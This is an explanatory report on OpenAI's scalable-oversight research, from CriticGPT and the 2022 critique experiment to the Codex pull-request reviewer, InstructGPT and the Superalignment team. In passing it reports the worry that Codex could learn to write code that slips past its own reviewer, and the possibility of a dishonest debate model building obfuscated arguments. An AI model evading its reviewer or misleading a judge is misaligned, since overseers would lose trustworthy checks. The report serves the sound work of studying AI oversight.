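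Contractors preferred model-written critiques even more strongly on planted bugs, choosing them over 80% of the time. CriticGPT had an advantage on that test because it had trained mostly on planted bugs. The researchers noticed that it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve programming. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a critique can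 also lead a reviewer to lower a rating without good reason. Even so, the reviews found hundreds of errors that ordinary labeling had missed.

The least encouraging result, reported in an appendix, is that critiques from an early model did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem. One solution passed its tests, and contractors had 20 minutes to pick it without running the code. The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that looked convincing, while the critic had only one attempt at spotting the error. As in 2022, the evidence for critics was weakest on comparisons, the task that matters most for RLHF.

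The researchers did not train a new ChatGPT on labels made with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better labels and therefore a better model, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent biases, which would make RLHF worse.

One result complicates the earlier worry that models detect flaws they can't explain. The researchers trained separate models to judge whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no verdict evidently doesn't capture all the flaws it can find.

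### Did labelers ever get the critic?

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its labeling work. In a December 2025 account of code review, it described CriticGPT as research that "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". It was writing about a tool for programmers, so the remark may not apply to labelers, who work on shorter answers and are paid to read critiques carefully.

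OpenAI did not say in that account whether the integration had continued, or name a deployed model trained on labels that people made with a critic's help. The entry under "Method or data reused" is therefore "unknown". The 2024 statement announced the start of the integration, which makes some use in labeling likely, but it is also consistent with a trial that the company soon dropped.

### A reviewer with the whole codebase

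The best-documented link between the critique experiment and a product is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change is added. Codex can review pull requests itself and comment on the problems it finds.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. The post says that CriticGPT and other earlier research "shaped our methods" but dealt with simpler tasks. CriticGPT was given short pieces of code in isolation, whereas a pull request may change a few lines in a program with thousands of files.

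Most earlier tools gave the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. Suppose a programmer changes a function to return nothing, instead of an empty list, when a customer has no orders. The new lines are correct by themselves, but another file counts the items in the list, so the program will now crash for every new customer. A reviewer can't detect this from the changed lines alone, but with access to the whole repository (the project's files), it can search for every use of the function and, if it can run code, test a customer with no orders.

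OpenAI had people evaluate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it the repository and letting it run code helped it find more of them with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further. The internet company Cloudflare had a similar experience with changed lines alone. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

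OpenAI has connected the Codex reviewer to CriticGPT, and CriticGPT to the critique experiment. In all three, a model points out specific flaws for a person to check. On this evidence the reviewer qualifies as "Design adopted", although its link to the experiment is indirect and OpenAI did not specify which methods CriticGPT had shaped. It is unknown whether the reviewer's training reused anything from 2022.

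### When a comment is worth making

Labelers have to read the critiques they receive, but programmers can turn a noisy tool off. OpenAI therefore accepted that its reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. It put precision (the share of comments that are right) ahead of recall (the share of real bugs found). Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

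value = P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where P is a probability and C is a cost. OpenAI did not publish the costs it assumed, so the examples below use invented ones, measured in minutes of a programmer's time. Checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 20.

| Suspected problem | Chance that it is real | Time saved if it is | Value of the comment |
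|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug, strong evidence | 80% | 120 minutes | 96 − 10 − 4 = 82 |
| Ordinary bug, weak evidence | 20% | 120 minutes | 24 − 10 − 16 = −2 |
| Serious security hole, a mere hunch | 2% | 6,000 minutes | 120 − 10 − 19.6 = 90.4 |

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

P(correct) > (C(verification) + C(false alarm)) / (C(saved) + C(false alarm))

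For the ordinary bug, this is 30/140, or about 21%. A true comment can still have negative value. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a researcher's private notebook, where reading the comment may be worse than leaving the typo alone.

If checking a comment takes 60 minutes instead of 10, the threshold for the ordinary bug rises from 21% to 57%. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz recalled several occasions when a comment on Trębacz's own code looked wrong but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to evaluate comments on other people's code, and they also found it difficult. Critiques were already hard to judge in 2022, and they still are, even though critics have improved.

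The third row of the table shows why the time lost to a false alarm matters so much. By the formula, the reviewer should report the hunch, even though 49 of every 50 such comments would be wrong. But programmers who see 49 wrong warnings may ignore the fiftieth. If this loss of trust raises the time lost to a false alarm from 20 minutes to 200, the value of reporting the hunch falls to −86. The right balance also depends on the project, so OpenAI lets developers tell the reviewer to report only problems that are certain and critical, or to share as many findings as possible.

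### From 100,000 pull requests a day to late 2026

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. It left comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in OpenAI's cloud service. Code changes followed 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Over 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

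These figures show that people use the reviewer's comments, but they are only a rough guide to whether the comments are right. An author may accept a wrong suggestion because it looks harmless, or put off fixing a real bug. Authors often had Codex make the change for them, which makes agreeing easier. The reactions come only from people who chose to leave one. OpenAI also reported that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes. That is closer to the result that matters, but OpenAI gave no numbers, and better coding models could have had the same effect.

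In a customer story, OpenAI describes a trial at Datadog, a monitoring software company, where Codex reviewed every pull request in one of the company's largest repositories. Many engineers found its feedback worth reading, whereas they had often ignored an earlier tool's suggestions because they seemed shallow or noisy. OpenAI published the story to promote Codex, so it is weak evidence of how typical that experience is.

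In March 2026 OpenAI introduced Codex Security, a separate reviewer for security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* (2026), it had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days of testing and reported 792 critical problems, or about one for every 1,500 changes. The tool tries to confirm a suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software and sometimes produces a working demonstration of an attack. A programmer can then run the demonstration instead of judging an argument, which makes the human check much easier. This helps only with flaws that a program can demonstrate, which excludes most of the omissions that labelers found in summaries in 2022.

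OpenAI also had more of its own code to review. It reported in July 2026 that its weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025. That month it let teams give the reviewer their own rules in a file called AGENTS.md. A team might require, for example, that any change to the billing code also update the audit log. Vaughan (2026), in *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md*, reports that the reviewer caught 58% of such project-specific problems without written rules and 98% with them. AgentPedia (2026), a guide for developers, cautions that these results come from OpenAI's own evaluation. The improvement also depends on somebody knowing the rule and writing it down, so it is weak evidence that the reviewer catches flaws nobody has anticipated.

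Codex still included code review in late 2026. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes general and security reviews on GitHub, which Codex can start automatically. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated errors with Codex GitHub reviews and pull request merges* warned users that a fault at GitHub might prevent automated reviews from reaching them.

### When a clean review replaces a careful one

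When OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, it advised using the model as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human review, according to Ticong in *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update*. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because a team may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer this way, though the company's measure of problems left in the code did not yet suggest a large effect.

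A useful automated reviewer could make code worse if people rely on it too much. Suppose a person catches 60% of serious bugs, the automated reviewer catches 50%, and their misses are independent. If the person still checks carefully, 20% of the bugs get through. If the person stops looking whenever the automated review is clean, 50% get through, compared with 40% when the person works alone.

The preference for precision makes a review with no comments even less reassuring. By design, the reviewer omits possible problems that are too uncertain or too minor to be worth a programmer's time, so a reader can't tell whether it found nothing or left something out.

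Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so a misunderstanding that leads it to write a bug could also lead it to approve the bug. In a test on problems people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But when the researchers reduced its computation, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. The test couldn't cover problems that nobody had found.

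Trębacz and colleagues also watch for the possibility that Codex will learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer. They have no direct measure of this, so they compare how often the reviewer makes useful comments on Codex's code and on people's code. So far they consider it similarly effective on both. But a drop in useful comments on Codex's code would be hard to interpret, because Codex could be making fewer mistakes or making mistakes that are harder for the reviewer to see.

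### Why training uses different checks

OpenAI also uses automated checks to train Codex to write code, but keeps them separate from the reviewer it offers customers. A training check should catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues accept that it will raise false alarms, since no programmer has to spend time investigating them. It can also use extra information about the task to determine what the code should do, while the deployed reviewer has to infer the author's intentions from code that may be unfinished or follow unfamiliar conventions.

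Training one model to both write and review code could make it worse at both. If Codex were rewarded for satisfying an over-sensitive checker, it might learn to write overcautious code in whatever style the checker scored highly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that these habits could carry over into its reviews and annoy users. They therefore train code review as a separate task and monitor how well the reviewer grades code from Codex itself.

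OpenAI has disclosed less about the training checks than about the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues call the checks reward models but do not say whether they write critiques, which models perform them, or whether any were developed from CriticGPT. The reviewer could also supply training data, since users' reactions and code changes show which comments were useful. In the talk, Trębacz described this as an opportunity to provide signals for recursive reward modeling but did not say that OpenAI had trained a model on those signals.

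OpenAI described an earlier kind of model grader more fully. During GPT-4's reinforcement learning, another copy of GPT-4 used a rubric written by people to classify some answers, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, a response with forbidden content, or a safe response. When OpenAI knew a request to be harmful, GPT-4 earned extra reward if the grader classified its answer as a proper refusal. It also earned extra reward for answering requests that OpenAI knew to be safe. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, though it had changed other parts of the training too.

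OpenAI later used model graders to score answers in the training of deep research, so the use of graders in training deployed models is well established. But a grader sends a score or a category to the training program, while the critics of 2022 and 2024 wrote comments for a person who made the final judgment. With a grader, people apply their judgment earlier, when they write the rubric, and an error the rubric doesn't cover can pass through training without anyone reading the answer.

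## Did the move to instruction following end this work?

In January 2021, eight months before it published the first of the three experiments, OpenAI was already offering customers an instruction-following model, meaning a general model trained to do what a user's request asks. That timing rules out the simplest version of the claim that OpenAI dropped the experiments when it turned to instruction following, which is one explanation for the gaps in the record.

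### Two lines of work, side by side

| Date | Instruction following | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | An early version enters OpenAI's API | |
| September 2021 | | Book experiment |
| December 2021 | | WebGPT |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default in the API | |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT paper | |
| June 2022 | | Critique experiment |
| August 2022 | | Plan for further work on assisted evaluation |

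On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its instruction-following models were the new default in its API, the service through which developers use its models. According to the post, the models had been in beta for more than a year, and a footnote dates an earlier version to January 2021. This is strong evidence because the company was describing its own product at the time. Fortune (2022) also reported the change but relied on Jan Leike, who co-wrote the post.

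Saunders and colleagues compared their critic with a model trained in the style of InstructGPT, so at least that part of the critique experiment must have come after OpenAI had worked out the InstructGPT method. Publication dates alone don't prove that the research overlapped, because papers can appear long after the work they describe.

Many of the same people worked on both scalable oversight and instruction following. The book paper shares five of its seven authors with the InstructGPT paper, WebGPT shares five of its 18, and the critique paper shares three of its seven. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu worked on all four. Ryan Lowe, who worked full-time on the book experiment for most of its duration, was one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team. The projects may well have competed for these people's time, but the papers don't show how they divided it.

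### What InstructGPT took from the experiments

GPT-3 was trained to continue text, which is often not what a user wants. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, whereas InstructGPT wrote the story.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained InstructGPT by applying the usual RLHF recipe to a wide range of requests (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Most of the requests came from people who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000, four to nine at a time. Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 36 for nine outputs. These overlap heavily and provide less information than 36 separate judgments, but WebGPT's labelers needed about ten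 minutes for a single comparison.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

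Training the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. OpenAI later said the human feedback took about 20,000 hours, roughly four times as many as for WebGPT.

The training procedure included no task decomposition, web browsing or model-written critiques. Ouyang and colleagues cite the book experiment as earlier work with RLHF and as an example of a task that people find hard to evaluate. They mention WebGPT only as something others could combine with their approach to make models more truthful. They also suggest that labelers could write critiques of a model's answers, which would give a richer signal than a ranking, but they didn't try this.

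OpenAI's January announcement comes closer to linking the book experiment with a product. In it, OpenAI called InstructGPT the first application of its alignment research to its product, and cited the book paper as part of that research. But the method that InstructGPT and the book summarizer shared, RLHF, is older than both. The citation doesn't show that OpenAI reused the book data or the tree of summaries, so the entry under "Method or data reused" is still "unknown".

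Even for its main product, OpenAI's public account of training was incomplete, and its short summaries are evidently a poor guide to the details of what it used. OpenAI said in a footnote to the announcement that the deployed models used the same feedback data as the paper's but "a similar but slightly different training method". It later described the method in an index of its models, since removed. According to researchers who quoted the index, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, one of the instruction-following models in the API, to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Picking the best outputs and learning from them bears only a slight resemblance to WebGPT's best-of-64 sampling. Although this method isn't reinforcement learning, in August 2022 OpenAI still called reinforcement learning from human feedback its main technique for aligning deployed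 models.

### Signs of a change in priority

John Schulman told Patel that instruction following was OpenAI's "flagship RL effort" because the company was deploying those models. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the first versions adapted for users relied on the instruction-following methods. Schulman recalled that these versions were so impressive that colleagues forgot about the chat project for a while.

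Schulman's comparison is good evidence about where OpenAI concentrated its reinforcement learning, but it was between instruction following and chat, the project that grew out of WebGPT. It didn't cover book summaries or critiques, and the critique experiment used no reinforcement learning.

The products seem not to have needed the experiments because people could already judge most of the models' output. In August 2022 OpenAI wrote that most tasks on its API "aren't very hard for humans to supervise". The prompts used to train InstructGPT fit this description. About 57% were requests to brainstorm or to generate text, such as a short story, which a person can judge by reading it. Only 4% were requests for a summary.

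The tasks were easy partly because OpenAI had left out hard ones. It generally told labelers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for and prompts whose purpose was very unclear. If a customer asked whether a contract clause was enforceable, for example, a labeler with no legal training would skip the question, and the model would get no feedback on it. Customers could still ask the model such questions, and it would answer.

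Labelers on the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, the same rate as on WebGPT. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement that the API tasks were easy to supervise, because two people can disagree about which of two stories is better without either having missed an error. Similar agreement rates can therefore result from very different problems.

Cost may have mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers may not adopt a method with a high "alignment tax", the added expense or lost performance that comes with making a model behave as intended. They worried mainly about lower scores on other tasks, which they reduced by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. Once trained, InstructGPT could answer in a single attempt, whereas WebGPT's best version made 64 attempts at every question and the book summarizer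 ran more than 200 times for a typical novel. This difference would probably have been relevant to product decisions, though OpenAI did not give it as a reason for choosing one method over another.

### The plan of August 2022

*Our approach to alignment research*, published on 24 August 2022, described what OpenAI planned to do next. Leike, Schulman and Wu, who wrote it, had all worked on InstructGPT. If instruction following had replaced the earlier research, their plan would probably show it.

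OpenAI described RLHF as a building block but did not expect it to be enough for much more capable systems, because some of their work would be too hard for people to check, such as a large codebase or a scientific paper. The same concern had motivated the experiments.

The authors' "main direction" for dealing with this was to train models that help people evaluate other models. They cited all three experiments as examples, along with a fourth still under way, a set of coding tasks chosen because people can't judge them reliably without help. At a later stage, AI systems would do most of the alignment research and people would review it. Assisted evaluation would then matter more, because the reviewers would be judging research they had not done.

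The critique experiment also fits the program that Leike had outlined at DeepMind. When he explained recursive reward modeling to a reader of the 2018 paper, he gave an example in which one model proposes a plan and another names the plan's biggest weakness. A person then decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is. Four years later, OpenAI's critic pointed out flaws in summaries for people to judge in the same way.

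The plan is strong evidence of what OpenAI's alignment researchers intended after InstructGPT, but weaker evidence of what the company paid for. The post ends with an appeal for job applicants and gives no budget or staff numbers for assisted evaluation.

### Did general models take over the specialized skills?

OpenAI may have stopped building separate summarizers, browsers and critics because its general models had learned to do those jobs. The critique paper has some early evidence for this. Saunders and colleagues asked an InstructGPT-style model to criticize summaries, giving it either an instruction alone or a few examples in the prompt. They found its critiques surprisingly helpful, given that it had not been trained on the task.

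The specialized critic still did better than the general model. The comparison also covered only summaries in which people had already found a flaw, so it didn't test whether the general model would invent problems in good summaries, and a model that did so could still look quite useful.

InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its feedback data. Ouyang and colleagues considered this important because people can't supervise a model on every task. If good behavior carries over from easy tasks to hard ones, developers need less direct oversight of the hard ones. They said more research was needed to find out how far this works in more capable models.

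Later products partly fit this explanation. Longer context windows let general models read a whole book, and the chat team put less emphasis on browsing because GPT-3.5 already had so much knowledge built in. But OpenAI trained a specialized critic again in 2024, and contractors preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's.

A general model may be able to write an excellent critique, but the critique affects training only if a labeler sees it or the training program uses it. The spread of skills like this to general models could explain why OpenAI had less need of separate models, but it doesn't show whether labelers kept getting help.

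### Too early for GPT-3?

Two people who had managed the book project later suggested that progress had also been slow because the models weren't good enough. In 2023 a commenter on the Alignment Forum asked Leike why research on debate and amplification seemed to have faded. Leike guessed that researchers had lost interest in toy tasks and in experiments that used only people, while language models had not been good enough "to do much beyond critique-writing". OpenAI had tried this a little in the early days of GPT-4.

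Paul Christiano went further in the same discussion, saying he still thought breaking tasks into parts was likely to be important for aligning AI. He believed people at all the leading laboratories were working on it. His main regret was that working on it for GPT-3 had been premature, because the approach benefits a lot from larger models.

The commenter had suspected a theoretical setback, the problem of obfuscated arguments. In a debate, a dishonest model may be able to build an argument with so many steps that its honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. The judge then can't tell the argument from a sound one. Leike replied that he had never seen good reason to believe that debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling would work for models of unlimited ability. He did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for some time on the tasks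 that interested OpenAI most. Christiano considered the problem a large part of the obstacle to unlimited scaling, but saw little sign yet of practical trouble with systems modestly better than people.

These recollections and opinions come from people with a stake in the research, but they agree with the results. Labels from the upper levels of the book tree had brought no measurable gain, and critiques were the form of help that worked best in 2022.

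### Critics of the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI, rejected the approach in OpenAI's plan, which they described as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". But they thought it very important that the company had a plan and had made it public, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Their colleague Rob Bensinger set out their view in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*.

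Other readers criticized the plan in detail. One worried that an assistant able to do useful alignment research would also speed up work on more powerful models, which already had more people than alignment did. By this reader's count, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment.

The most relevant objection to the experiments is to their assumption that checking work is easier than doing it. Saunders and colleagues had named this as a limitation of their own approach. Someone who asks a model how to solve climate change may need answers to hard economic questions to judge the reply, and those answers may depend on predictions about the climate, so help with judging the reply leads back to the original problem.

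In his replies to critics, Leike distinguished a strong and a weak form of the assumption. The strong form is that people without help can reliably avoid accepting bad research proposals. He thought this was probably false, and pointed out that if it were true, ordinary RLHF might be enough. The weak form is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He was generally optimistic about this, and the critique experiment is a small piece of evidence for it.

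He also argued that it was acceptable for reviewers to miss good proposals as long as they didn't accept bad ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are good. A reviewer who accepts only one of the ten, and nothing bad, has a good proposal to use and can ask for another 1,000. If a reviewer accepts all ten along with 20 bad ones, two thirds of the accepted proposals are bad. By this standard the 2022 results are less encouraging, because labelers with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

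### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI gave this line of research more resources than ever before. It formed the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed, within four years, to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

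The announcement linked to the critique experiment and listed scalable oversight first among its methods. Leike confirmed that OpenAI would go on with debate and recursive reward modeling. His best guess was that scalable oversight would be a large part of aligning the automated researcher, because it would provide very precise training signals. But the program now also included research on how models generalize from easy tasks to hard ones, on interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) and on deliberately misaligned test models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised the commitment but didn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

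The team lasted less than a year. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *Jan Leike*, a secondary source that quotes his public statements. The team's CriticGPT appeared the following month, and the Codex reviewer followed in 2025. OpenAI thus continued its work on critiques after the team ended, but without the group that had promised to build on them.

### The next steps that OpenAI named

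Saunders and colleagues proposed training a model on judgments that people had made with a critic's help, which is the central step in recursive reward modeling. In 2025, Trębacz still described this as an opportunity. That is a long time for it to remain a proposal, although OpenAI could have taken the step without publishing the results.

The 2022 paper also proposed "critiquers of critiquers", models that would help people judge another model's critiques. OpenAI avoided needing them for CriticGPT by training it with planted bugs, but this method works only while people can create the flaws they want a critic to find. Researchers elsewhere have tested critiques of critiques, with mixed results.

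In August 2022 OpenAI hoped to release the coding tasks "soon". They would have addressed two weaknesses of the critique experiment, whose task was easy and had no answer key. A programmer may be unable to tell by reading which of two solutions is correct, but a good set of tests can show it afterward. Researchers could then measure whether a critic had led the programmer to the right choice.

CriticGPT's researchers later ran a test much like this on difficult programming problems. The problems may have come from the promised set, but the similarity between the tests doesn't establish that. It is unknown whether OpenAI ever released the set.
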